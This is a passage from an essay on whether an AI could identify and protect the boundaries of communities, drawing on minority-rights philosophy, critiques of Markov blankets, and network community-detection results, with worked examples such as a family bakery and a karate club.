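Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, also starts from individuals, but he thinks a group can have protection without trapping its members. In his view, people need a secure culture to give them meaningful options, and members of a minority did not choose to be born into a culture that the majority could easily overwhelm. *Multicultural Citizenship* therefore distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. External protections, such as a rule against selling tribal land to outsiders, shield a group from the larger society's decisions. A group uses internal restrictions, such as a ban on leaving the tribe's religion, to control its own members. According to *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, Kymlicka considers external protections "clearly justified" because they correct inequalities that nobody chose, but he generally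 opposes internal restrictions on basic liberties.

Kymlicka (2019), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, adds that the effects of individual human rights depend on justice between groups. Suppose a government pays settlers to move to a minority's homeland until they are the majority, and they then vote to close the minority's schools. Each settler has only used the freedom to move and the right to vote. An AI that checked only for violations of individual rights might find none.

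For an AI, Kymlicka's distinction suggests a boundary that stops intruders but lets members out. But a single rule often both protects a community from outsiders and restricts its members. A ban on selling tribal land to outsiders also makes it hard for members to use their plots as security for loans. If elders ask an AI not to teach the majority language to the community's children, they are keeping out an outside influence but also narrowing the children's choices.

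Okin objects that Kymlicka looks mainly for formal discrimination, such as denying women the vote, when most discrimination happens quietly at home. She doubts that any culture, minority or majority, would pass his test if it were applied to home life. She argues that a girl's self-respect depends on her place within her culture at least as much as on whether the culture survives. She also rejects his exception for "national minorities" such as indigenous peoples, whom he would not force to become liberal. Kymlicka regards a national group as liberal if people can join it by adopting its culture instead of by descent. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley finds this criterion much more troublesome in real cases than he allows.

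Kukathas, Okin and Kymlicka agree that groups matter for the sake of individuals, but this does not settle the political argument over how an AI should treat communities. Kukathas would tell it to leave communities alone, while Okin would want it to hear from the daughters in them. Kymlicka would have it protect communities from outsiders, usually on condition that the daughters are free.

### A friendship with its own membrane

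A simpler way to put individuals first is to write them into the AI's instructions. This came up in the comments on a post by Chris Lakin, who writes about boundaries in AI safety and calls them membranes. A commenter suggested that two friends who work well together are "an aggregate being" with a new membrane that needs protecting. The commenter thought the same of romances, families, parties, companies and cities, each with a membrane as strong as its participants' efforts to preserve it. Lakin answered that there are many possible membranes that people don't actually value. The commenter wanted a mathematical measure that would pick out agents of every kind and give most of the weight to individual humans without anyone hardcoding that priority.

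Lakin asked why it shouldn't be hardcoded. The commenter conceded it might serve as a backstop, but wondered about dogs and about people outside the protected group, such as those outside a state.

The commenter is right about dogs, since a list of humans leaves out other creatures that can suffer. The worry about foreigners applies to a list of citizens, but not to a list of everyone. Hardcoding also avoids a problem the commenter didn't address, which is that a general measure of agency might rank a well-run company above a confused old man. Few people would want an AI to act on that ranking.

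Ana and Ben's friendship can still matter even if it has no boundary of its own. One could widen each friend's boundary to include the friendship. An AI that secretly deleted their messages to each other would then violate both of their boundaries, even though it had not acted on either of them directly. But if the friendship lies inside Ana's boundary, Ben seems to violate her boundary when he stops calling. Widening the boundaries therefore works only with a rule that outsiders may not break up a friendship but either friend may leave it. This is Kymlicka's distinction applied to a group of two, and it works better here than for a nation because everyone can see who the two friends are.

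The rule is harder to apply if Ben stops calling because he prefers talking to an AI companion. The companion is an outsider, but Ben chose it. If his choice settles the matter, the widened boundary doesn't protect Ana, and if it doesn't, her boundary limits whom Ben may talk to.

### A living language

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that some goods are irreducibly social. Speakers of a living language, for example, enjoy a shared way of talking, with its jokes and forms of politeness, that exists only because others understand it too. A dam is also a public good, since nobody can protect one house in a valley from a flood without protecting its neighbours, but each household benefits separately from staying dry.

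Suppose 101 households speak a minority language. Each gains one unit of value for every other household that brings up its children in the language, and bringing up its own children in it costs 10 units of effort. If k other households do so, a household receives

k − 10 if it passes the language on, and k if it does not.

When all the families pass the language on, each receives 100 − 10 = 90. An AI then offers every family a free tutor who speaks only the majority language. If one family accepts, it saves the effort and receives 100, while each of the others loses 1. Accepting is better for each family whatever the others do, so they all accept, and each ends up with 0.

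The AI has entered no home uninvited, and it has 101 valid consents, yet each household is 90 units worse off. The example shows that an AI can't protect individuals just by respecting each one's boundary and asking each one's permission. It doesn't refute the claim that only individuals matter, because an individualist can count that loss too.

If each speaker's boundary were widened to include the language, any family that accepted the tutor would violate the boundaries of a hundred others. The AI could instead put the question to all the households together, and in this example they would vote to keep the language. But it would need to know whether families who had moved away or were still learning the language had a vote. An individualist might reply that the AI should ask everyone the decision affects, whether or not they count as members. That avoids defining the community, but people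 will still argue over who is affected.

Taylor takes his challenge further by defending Quebec's efforts to ensure that future generations will include French speakers. The province's laws generally prevent French-speaking parents from sending their children to publicly funded English schools, so they restrict the community's own members as well as defending it against outsiders. Suppose instead that the children grow up happily in English and never miss French. Once the last French speakers have died, no living person has lost anything, however widely the AI draws individual boundaries.

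Kukathas would accept this outcome, because he thinks communities that can't keep their members' loyalty will wither. *Cultural Success*, a chapter on minority rights, takes the middle position that liberal theory may support a right to fair treatment in pursuing one's culture but not, in general, a right to that culture's success. Someone who thinks the disappearance of French from Quebec would be a loss beyond the grief of its last speakers is no longer a normative individualist, and adjusting boundaries won't settle their disagreement with people who are.

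### Institutions that stop needing people

A similar process could happen to the whole economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. For over a century, roughly 60% of American national income has gone to labour. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reasons to educate people and listen to them. If AI does the work more cheaply, those reasons weaken even if everyone keeps the right to vote.

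This can happen without any AI seizing power. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens' consent. People could also lose influence over culture, as AI companions, advisers and entertainers take over roles that people used to fill. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists are in some ways more productive than ever although their peoples have little influence over the states around them. In a worse version, people can no longer afford land or energy.

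*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption affects how likely the scenarios are, but a scenario only has to be possible to serve as an objection to individual boundaries. At each step someone accepts a cheaper service or a better offer, and nobody breaks into anyone's body or home.

An individualist could widen each person's boundary again to include some influence over the economy and the state. If this means keeping one's present share of influence, almost any success violates somebody's boundary, because one person's share can't rise unless another's falls. If it means keeping a vote, the requirement is too weak, because everyone in the scenario may still have one. The AI also can't treat the loss as a broken promise, as the boundary compilation did for an AI that abandons the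 people who rely on it, because few employers or governments ever promised to keep needing people.

Drawing a boundary around the collective would not help much either. A state that no longer needs its citizens could keep its borders, ministries and register of citizens unchanged, and a firm without workers could keep its equipment and trade secrets. An AI that tracked only boundary crossings would miss the change unless it also measured something like how much of a government's revenue would disappear if its citizens stopped working.

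## Whether the mathematics finds a boundary or assumes one

On the causal view, Rosa's lawyer and the supermarket chain would measure the same boundary around the bakery, but only if measuring is how they find out who is inside. If they have to decide that before they start, they will argue about it then, and no measurement will settle the disagreement.

### A blanket in a model and an edge in the world

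Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that scientists use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it for Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Anyone who knows the values of the variables in one variable's blanket can ignore the rest of the network when estimating that variable, which saves a lot of computing. This kind of blanket is a feature of the diagram. Around 2012, Friston and others began to treat blankets as real features of cells and people, which would cease to exist without them. Bruineberg and colleagues call the two kinds "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence for Friston blankets.

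Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013 to show how a boundary might emerge in a primordial soup. Particles drift through a fluid, exerting mechanical and electrochemical forces on their near neighbours, until they settle into a blob. To find the blanket, Friston made a table showing which particles affect which others electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected ones, and called them internal. He then used the table to work out their blanket. The blanket, when coloured in on the screen, surrounds the eight particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

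Bruineberg and colleagues find the ring unsurprising because particles that affect only nearby particles will be surrounded by the ones they affect. They also ask why the table leaves out the mechanical forces, which were also part of the simulation. Someone who included those forces, or started from a different eight particles, could have drawn a different membrane in the same soup.

Groups raise the same problem. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 article by Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, which gives the surface of a cell and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web surrounding a particular province" as examples of possible Markov blankets. Nobody can choose the nodes that surround a province without already knowing where the province is, and two peoples who dispute its limits will choose different nodes.

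### Two blankets for one bakery

Finding a Pearl blanket is mechanical once there is a starting point. Call one variable internal. Its blanket then consists of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it), its children (the variables it points to) and its co-parents (whatever else points to its children). Suppose a model of Rosa's bakery has six variables, connected like this:

Rosa's advice → daughter's order → loaves baked → loaves sold

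flour delivered → loaves baked

rival's price → loaves sold

The blanket depends on what we call internal:

| Internal | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's order | Rosa's advice, loaves baked, flour delivered | Loaves sold, rival's price |
| Loaves baked | Daughter's order, flour delivered, loaves sold, rival's price | Rosa's advice |
| Both | Rosa's advice, flour delivered, loaves sold, rival's price | Nothing |

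Every row is correct. Rosa is at the edge of the bakery if we start from her daughter's office and outside it if we start from the ovens, and the arrows give no reason to prefer either starting point. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same comparison in a larger network with eighteen hidden variables. When they label a different variable internal, they get a different blanket. They conclude that a blanket doesn't define what is inside, because nobody can identify the blanket until they have chosen what to count as internal.

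The rival's price belongs to the blanket around the ovens because it helps to explain the bakery's sales. If the bakery sold a lot of bread on a day when the shop across the road was charging very little, it probably baked a lot, so the rival's price is informative even to someone who already knows the sales figures. Bruineberg and colleagues found that active-inference researchers treat variables like this, called co-parents, inconsistently. Some classify them as part of an agent's senses or its actions, and others don't mention them. An AI that protected the blanket as a boundary would have to decide whether a competitor's prices are part of that boundary.

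According to one of the more than thirty commentaries published with the article, nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and the need for extra assumptions makes blankets neither arbitrary nor merely useful fictions. This is a reasonable defence of the science. A biologist who studies a liver and one who studies the whole patient draw different boundaries, and both are studying something real. But on this view, boundaries lose the feature that attracted Critch, which was that parties with little else in common could agree on them. If the chain starts from the ovens and Rosa's lawyer starts from the daughter's order, they can both do the calculation correctly and still disagree about Rosa.

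A defender could instead calculate the blanket for every possible starting point and keep the best one, but the choice would then depend on what "best" means. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, who work in Friston's tradition, accept this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They write that finding a blanket shows only that one could divide the system there, and that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. Choosing among blankets requires a further principle, which they admit comes from outside Friston's theory.

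### Arbitrary, or relative to a purpose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the criticism from boundaries to agency as a whole. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. They start from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that establishing any of these four properties requires first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about what to count.

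The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what acts and observes, or just another object. One can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Important quantities, such as the program's best strategy, can change with the choice.

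The other three properties also depend on the analyst's choices. Whether something is the source of an action depends on which variables are in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can count as having the goal of 20°, and a rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill, unless we add a principle that rules such goals out. A fixed rule that turns each input into an output is adaptive if any change in the output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

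This also applies to a company. Suppose the bakery's shareholders vote to sell. If the model has a variable for what each shareholder wants, the source of the decision is the daughter, because her 60% settles the vote, but if it has only a variable for the company's resolution, the source is the company. An AI using the model to identify whose decision it was would get an answer that depends on which variables the modeller included.

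*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, and so not objective. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information from outside, with agency possible only in the highest. But a fact can be objective and still depend on a frame of reference. A seated train passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, and both are true regardless of anyone's opinion.

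Physicists have a formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, so observers in different frames can check each other's results. Abel and colleagues have no equivalent formula. They offer a philosophical argument, leave a rigorous definition of a frame to later work, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One principle they mention, which they trace to Dennett, is to choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations.

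Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is stronger than their examples support. In Bohr's example, what the person is doing gives us a reason to include the stick or leave it out. The same is true of groups once someone states a purpose. If the purpose is to keep the rye recipe secret, the relevant boundary runs around the people who know the recipe and the places where copies exist, and an investigator could find it. If the purpose is to divide the money from a sale, the boundary runs around the people listed in the share register. So the boundaries of groups are mostly relative to a purpose and not arbitrary. But people who disagree about a boundary often disagree about its purpose too. Rosa's children may well disagree about whether the bakery exists to make money or to keep the family together.

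We can see how much the frame matters by checking what stays inside under every frame. For a healthy adult, any sensible frame includes almost all the same cells, though frames may differ over a stick or a pacemaker. For the bakery, the share register gives three people, the family gives five, and the workplace gives Rosa, twenty-one staff and perhaps the daughter. Of the twenty-five people involved, only the daughter could be in all three groups, and if she doesn't work there, nobody is. Frame dependence is therefore a minor problem for an AI that protects bodies but a serious one for an AI that protects firms.

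### A member of two groups

Even if everyone agreed on the variables and the purpose, Markov blankets would give strange results for people who belong to more than one group.

Let S be a woman who belongs to a family and works for a firm. Let F stand for the rest of the family and W for the rest of the firm. None of her relatives has ever met any of her colleagues, so S is the only link between them. News may start with S and spread both ways, or start on one side and reach the other through her. In either case,

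P(F, W | S) = P(F | S) × P(W | S)

Someone who knows everything about S can learn nothing more about the firm by studying the family. S is therefore a Markov blanket, by definition, and forms the boundary between the two groups. Although she belongs to both, she is not in the interior of either.

We could try to put her inside the family. The interior is then F and S, the outside is W, and nothing is left to stand between them. An empty blanket screens the inside from the outside only if the two were independent to begin with:

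P(F, S, W) = P(F, S) × P(W)

This is false, because S and her colleagues affect each other all day. One could move the boundary outwards to the colleagues she deals with directly, but then people who have never met the family would form its boundary. One could also divide S into two roles, S at home and S at work, but the roles share a memory, so the boundary would fall inside her mind.

The same reasoning applies to every member of a group who has a direct tie to someone outside it. In a firm of a hundred people, each person might have outside ties of five kinds, through a family, a church, a sports club, a union and a child's school. If each person has each kind of tie with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance of having none is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so about three of the hundred people are in the interior. If everyone at the firm lives with somebody who doesn't work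 there, the interior contains no people, only things such as files and machines.

This matters because, on Critch's account, influence that arrives through the proper part of the boundary is not infiltration. If S is part of the firm's boundary, a rival who wins her over at a family wedding has not infiltrated the firm. And if nearly every employee is part of the boundary, an AI that only watched for leaks would have little reason to object when someone tried to win over the staff one at a time.

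Ignoring weak ties is a sensible response, but someone has to set the threshold, and the amount of information that a tie carries changes. An accountant who plays in a band and never mentions work there is in the firm's interior for practical purposes, because hardly any information about the firm passes through the band. When a rumour of redundancies goes round, the accountant will talk about it with the band, and the tie will no longer be weak. The firm's interior would therefore shrink in a crisis, which is when the firm most needs protection.

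The derivation also has a limit. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) point out in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time. In real life, the family and the firm both act on S. Suppose each independently has a crisis on a given day with probability 1/2, and S cancels her evening out if either does. If we know only that she cancelled, the probability of a family crisis is 2/3. If we then learn that the firm had no crisis, it rises to 1. S no longer screens the family from the firm, and by the rule for co-parents the family becomes part of the firm's blanket.

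Critch's infiltration avoids this result because whatever reaches the firm's interior from one moment to the next still comes through S. But both sides control S, so Garrabrant's doubt about sorting features into active and passive applies to her, as it does to anyone with two loyalties.

### Boundaries that move

Groups replace their members, much as bodies replace their cells. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, another of the commentaries on Bruineberg's article, argues that living systems differ from machines by continually destroying and regenerating their boundaries. On this view, organisms don't have stable Markov blankets, and neither does any model that captures what they need in order to exist. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make the related argument that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind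 of statistical description, so it can't be used to identify which of them produce their own boundaries.

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, stated the difficulty with movement precisely, using an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the variables in a model describe places at particular times, such as the eastern pasture on Tuesday. A camp of Basseri nomads goes east if it has rained there and west if it hasn't. A set of variables that covers only the eastern pasture will sometimes miss the camp. A set that covers both pastures always contains the camp, but also contains a pasture where the camp isn't. No fixed set contains all of the camp and nothing else. The modeller could add a variable for the camp, but would first have to identify the camp without using Markov blankets.

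Demski withdrew the objection after a commenter pointed out that a blanket can consist of anything one can calculate from the model's original variables, not just the variables themselves. An example is the temperature of a person's skin, wherever the skin is. The commenter then raised a possible reply, that anyone who knows which quantities to calculate presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski did not accept this, because one can know that skin temperature, the light falling on the skin and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

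Demski seems to be right about bodies, because a physical test can recognise skin anywhere. For the camp, the corresponding quantity would be something like "what the camp's members see and hear", and nobody can calculate that without a rule for who is a member. The Basseri might supply a simple rule, such as whoever moved on together this morning. Two factions of a divided church would supply different rules, and each rule might define a perfectly good blanket. The commenter's answer therefore makes blankets work for things that move, but applying it to groups means including a membership rule in the formula.

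It also has a drawback that Demski noticed. A blanket made of calculated quantities may have no simple relation to causes, and Critch needs causes to distinguish input from output. Another commenter suggested starting from a simplified causal model in which every change to a high-level variable, such as the camp's location, corresponds consistently to changes in the detailed model. That might work, but someone would still have to choose the high-level variables. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a record of an earlier conversation, Demski says he knows of no other framework that would work, though he sees no fundamental reason one can't exist.

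### An algorithm for moving blankets

Beck and Ramstead have built an algorithm that lets a boundary move. It takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element, at each moment, as environment, boundary or interior. Labels can change later, but an element must be part of the boundary before it can pass from the interior to the environment. The algorithm also summarises each of the three classes with a few hidden variables, and the interior's variables can affect the environment's only through the boundary's. Among the labellings that fit the measurements, it favours those that give the simplest description of the whole system. This preference for simplicity is the further principle that Beck and Ramstead took from outside Friston's theory.

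They tested the algorithm on four simulations:

| System | What the algorithm labelled as an object |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that knock into each other | Usually the swinging balls on either side; sometimes only those on one side |
| A burning fuse | Usually the flame; in some runs the burnt stretch behind it |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that loops chaotically around two centres | The point, while it is near the left-hand centre |
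| A cell-like cluster of particles | Five objects, including an early and a late membrane and a loose and a tight nucleus |

The algorithm followed a flame along a fuse until the flame went out. This is a real success, because critics had used flames as a counterexample to Markov blankets, since a flame moves along a fuse without taking any of the fuse with it. An older method with fixed blankets did much worse on Newton's cradle, where it found one object centred on the middle ball no matter how the balls moved.

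The algorithm also gives two good answers for Newton's cradle. In the more common one, the swinging balls are the object, the still balls are the environment, and the boundary exists only at the instant of a collision. In the other, the still balls are the boundary between the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead count this in the algorithm's favour because people also see the cradle both ways, and one of their aims was to match human intuition. But when people dispute a group's boundary, their intuitions about it are what they disagree on, so matching those intuitions would do little to settle the dispute.

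The method gave the simulated cell's membrane a new label when it grew rotating arms, and gave the nucleus a new label when it tightened. It also kept switching the labels of eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane from one to the other and back. If someone ran the same method on a government department, it might well label the department as a new object after every reorganisation, and an AI protecting the old object would then have nothing to protect.

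Before the algorithm can run, the user has to decide what to measure, how many objects to allow for (eleven in the case of the cell), how many hidden variables each object may have, and how many roles an element can play within each class. The version that Beck and Ramstead tested also treats all change as linear and lets labels change regardless of what the object is doing. They say that it divides systems sensibly but that its predictions are unreliable.

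Applying the algorithm to a parish is much harder than applying it to five balls, because nobody has a full record of what a community's members do or knows in advance how many communities a city contains. Two other obstacles would remain even with more data. The algorithm gives each element exactly one label at a time, so S could belong to her family or her firm but not to both. It also requires everyone who leaves a group to spend time at its edge. Many people do, for instance while working out their notice, but a parliament can make thousands of citizens foreigners in an instant, and the algorithm cannot represent that change.

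### Splits and mergers

Institutions also divide and combine. A church may split over doctrine, for instance, and two firms may merge. People then argue about which successor is the original, often because a name or a building goes with the answer. Doubrovinski, who proved that a square pattern in one cellular automaton splits into four individuals, also proposes a general way to follow individuals through such events. (The paper credits the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 with formulating the definitions and proving the results.)

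The central concept is a lineage, a series of regions of the grid, one for each moment, that meets two conditions. The content can change by only a few bits from each region to the next, and someone who altered an earlier region must be able to work out the alteration from any later one. Everything in a lineage may eventually be replaced, as long as it happens gradually. A firm that replaces its staff one at a time could therefore remain the same individual, as most people would say it does.

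Doubrovinski shows that watching a system is not enough to count the individuals in it. In one proof, two identical patterns sit still on a grid forever. Under one set of rules, a change to the first pattern would never reach the second. Under another set, part of the change would. Since nobody makes a change, both sets of rules produce the same history, and no measurement of that history alone can distinguish them. Similarly, someone who only watches two shops with the same sign and the same prices may be unable to tell whether they are one business or two.

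The account has a sensible answer to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces its planks one by one while someone else stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Before the work starts, a change to the ship would affect both later ships, so there is one individual. Once the planks are in storage, a change to them affects only the rebuilt ship, and a change to the hull affects only the repaired one, so there are two. Doubrovinski holds that there is no further answer about which ship is the original. An AI could likewise say that both halves of a divided church descend from the original, with no further answer about which half is the original church. That would be true, and it may be all that the causal facts can establish, but it wouldn't settle which half gets the cathedral.

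After the square pattern splits, half of the eastern copy and half of the western copy together form a region that is the same size as the parent and contains everything needed to reconstruct it. Doubrovinski calls this a chimera. It does not count as a descendant, because an extra condition requires all the parts of a descendant to be connected by direct influence. The condition works well on a grid, but applied to people it would also exclude a scattered nation whose communities had lost touch, even if they preserved the whole of its tradition between them.

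Doubrovinski defines mergers too but proves less about them, and leaves open the problem of building an automaton in which individuals provably separate and rejoin. The definition may be part of the difficulty. It treats two lineages as one individual at a given moment if a change to one would reach the other at any later time in the period under study. Suppose a church splits in 1900 and reunites in 1960, and the reunited church is still affected by whatever happened to either half. A change to one half in 1930 would then reach the church that both halves became, so the definition counts the halves as one individual in 1930 and does not register the split. If the study ended in 1950, the same definition would count them as two.

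The paper's measure of how far a genealogy departs from a simple tree is

lines − individuals + separate pieces

where an individual counts once for each date. If we record one church in 1890, two in 1930 and one in 1970, four lines join them and the measure is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. If the two halves count as one in 1930, it is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, the same as for a church that never divided. An AI that wanted to know in 1930 how many churches to respect would need to know whether they were going to make up.

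Doubrovinski's theory also takes as given the rule that governs the grid and the division into cells that one can change separately. Doubrovinski says that information does not determine this division. In a society, nobody knows the rule, and deciding whether the cells should be people, households or offices is close to the original question of where the boundaries are.

The test is also very demanding. To establish that a later region carries the effects of an earlier one, one must be able to recover at least three quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region. A ten-by-ten square of cells that are either on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents. On a simple grid, a mathematician can prove what would happen in every case. With a church, someone would have to replace its leaders, rewrite its creed or empty its bank account and see who was affected. Historians can learn something from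 times when such things happened, but an AI that did them deliberately to locate the church's boundary would violate that boundary.

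## What data on networks and cultures show

Researchers can rarely experiment on real groups, for example by changing a church's creed to see who reacts, so they work from records such as friendship ties or survey answers. Network scientists treat people as nodes and their interactions as links, then use community detection algorithms to sort the nodes into groups based on the pattern of links. If outsiders can infer a group's boundary from people's behaviour, as the causal view holds, these algorithms should find it.

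### One club, two good divisions

In the stochastic blockmodel, a standard method, everyone belongs to one group, and the chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups:

P(i and j have a link) = ω(group of i, group of j)

A division's score is the number of bits needed to record the whole network for someone who already knows the groups and the ωs, where each ω is the share of pairs of people within a group, or between two groups, that have a link. The best division needs the fewest bits. People can belong to the same group without being friends if they deal with similar others, as stallholders in a market mostly deal with customers.

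A hypothetical club has eighteen members, split into two rival camps of nine. Each camp has a leader who is friends with all eight followers. Two pairs of followers in each camp are also friends, and so are the two leaders.

| Division | Bits needed to record the friendships |
|---|---|
| No groups | 88 |
| The two camps | 69 |
| Leaders and followers | 57 |

The blockmodel does not pick out the camps because it assumes that everyone in a group is equally likely to have links. The leaders have nine friends each and the followers have one or two, so a group that mixes them fits badly. A "degree-corrected" version of the model allows some members of a group to have more links than others. Under that version, dividing the club into camps saves about 15 bits compared with having no groups, while dividing it into leaders and followers saves only about 5. The camps are therefore the better grouping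 under this version, even though the friendships are the same.

The best-known dataset in network science comes from a karate club. In the 1970s, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded the social ties among the club's 34 members. The club split in two after a political dispute between supporters of its president and supporters of its instructor. Network scientists have since used the dataset to test whether algorithms can recover the two factions from the ties.

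Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, scored many ways to divide the club in two. The scores had two peaks, one close to the factions and the other at a division into leaders and followers. The leader-follower division scored higher under the ordinary blockmodel, while the factions scored higher under the degree-corrected model. Other common methods divide the club into more than two groups.

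Someone who knows about the split will probably conclude that the degree-corrected model is better. Peel and colleagues point out that if Zachary had recorded the names of the club's four officers instead of the factions, the ordinary model would have looked better, even though the network and the process that produced it would have been the same.

Most algorithms also put one member, "Person number 9", on the wrong side. He supported the president during the dispute and had more ties to the president's group, but he joined the instructor's. He was two weeks away from his black-belt exam, and joining the president's faction would have meant retraining as a novice. A rule about belts therefore determined his membership, despite his friendships. An AI that protected the instructor's new club by excluding the president's friends would have excluded him.

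### What a network leaves open

Researchers have had similar trouble with networks larger than the karate club. They usually judge an algorithm by whether it recovers a label people already have, such as their ethnicity or the faction they joined. For high-school friendships, the label could be a student's year group or race, and the division that counts as correct depends on which one researchers choose. In a network of American political blogs, researchers credited algorithms for separating liberals from conservatives, but later analysis suggested that dividing each camp further describes the network better. The labels can also come from the wrong season, as the teams' conferences did in a popular dataset of college football games.

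Peel and colleagues propose a way to check whether a label matters. They calculate how many bits it takes to describe the network when people are grouped by the label, then shuffle the labels at random many times and count how often the shuffled labels need as few bits. They tried this on a law firm where a sociologist had recorded the networks of friendship, collaboration and advice among the lawyers. Several of the lawyers' attributes passed the test in all three networks, and the researchers conclude that it would be arbitrary to treat any one attribute as the firm's true division.

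They also prove two theorems. The first is that a network does not determine its true groups, because different groups and different processes can produce exactly the same links. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (McCarthy, Chen and Ebner, 2019) gives a simple example. The same network could arise if everyone were in a group of their own and a process fixed exactly which groups were linked, or if everyone were in one big group and formed links at random.

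A scientist would reasonably dismiss some of these explanations as far-fetched, but only by relying on knowledge about people that the network does not contain. In the karate club, neither of the leading divisions is far-fetched.

The other theorem is that no method is best over all problems. Every method has the same average accuracy over all possible combinations of true groups and link-forming process. McCarthy and colleagues found that the original proof was only approximate, because a method that always puts everyone in one group, or everyone in a group alone, would do very slightly better than the rest. They give an exact version of the theorem with a corrected measure of accuracy. The correction hardly matters in practice, because the error is at most one divided by the number of ways to divide the network, and even the 25 people connected with Rosa's bakery can be divided in about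 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways.

This theorem is less damaging to the causal view than it sounds, because the average gives equal weight to every conceivable truth, including ones in which groups have nothing to do with who knows whom. In real communities, the two are related. Peel and colleagues say that community detection remains useful, and that a method suited to a particular kind of group may well outperform others at finding it. If an AI had to find out which neighbours would look after each other's children, someone who understood neighbourhoods could probably choose a method that did well. But that person would have to say what kind of group the AI was looking for, so the result would still depend on the frame, as described in the previous section.

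### Hamlets around a lake

The size of the groups is another thing that people may have to specify. Many algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number one would expect by chance:

Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of its members' link counts. The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if everyone kept their current number of links but formed them at random.

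Now imagine hamlets spaced around a lake. Each has five residents who all know one another, which makes ten links, and one link joins each hamlet to the next. Anyone looking at a map of these friendships would say that each hamlet is a community. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, analysed this network, a ring of small cliques, and compared treating each clique as a group with merging neighbours into pairs. Their formulas give these values:

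| Division | Modularity with 20 hamlets | Modularity with 30 hamlets |
|---|---|---|
| Each hamlet separate | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Neighbours in pairs | 0.855 | 0.888 |

With 20 hamlets, the method identifies each one as a separate community, but with 30 it merges neighbours. In general, hamlets of m people stay separate only if m(m − 1) + 2 is greater than the number of hamlets, which for five residents means fewer than 22. This happens because the method compares the actual links with the number expected by chance. In a larger network, that expected number is lower for any two particular hamlets, so the single link between neighbours counts as stronger evidence that they belong together. Adding hamlets on the far side of the lake can therefore cause the method to merge two hamlets whose own links have not changed.

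Fortunato and Barthélemy also describe a network with two groups of twenty and two groups of five, where the method merges the two small groups but not the large ones. An AI that used this method to list a region's communities would tend to lump together the small minorities that most need protection.

They recommend looking inside each group that the method finds for smaller ones. Other researchers change the method. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) reports a test on a ring of 50 five-person cliques. The standard method recovered all 50 only when the analyst raised a "resolution" setting from its default of 1 to somewhere between 5 and 40. A modified method recovered them at the default setting when the analyst specified that communities have between two and eight members. Both ranges are wide, so a rough idea of the right size is enough.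 But the analyst must have some idea, and people who disagree about whether a valley contains one people or six will supply different ranges.

By a common definition, some methods are free of this problem. The definition calls a method "resolution-limit-free" if removing some of the groups it finds from the network would leave the remaining groups as the best answer. The Constant Potts Model, which compares each group's density of links with a threshold chosen by the user, meets this definition. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that a method that puts everyone with any connection into one group meets it too. Such a method would treat the whole lakeside as a single community.

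### How much of culture follows borders

Hamlets at least have friendships that one can map. A culture may include millions of people who have never met, so researchers usually compare what people believe and value. Most of this research has used countries as its units. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, asked whether that is justified. They combined 558 studies that used the values framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which has four main dimensions:

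- **Power distance** is how far people accept unequal power as normal.
- **Individualism** is how far they act as individuals instead of as members of a group.
- **Masculinity** is how far they put success and competition ahead of care and quality of life.
- **Uncertainty avoidance** is how nervous unclear situations make them.

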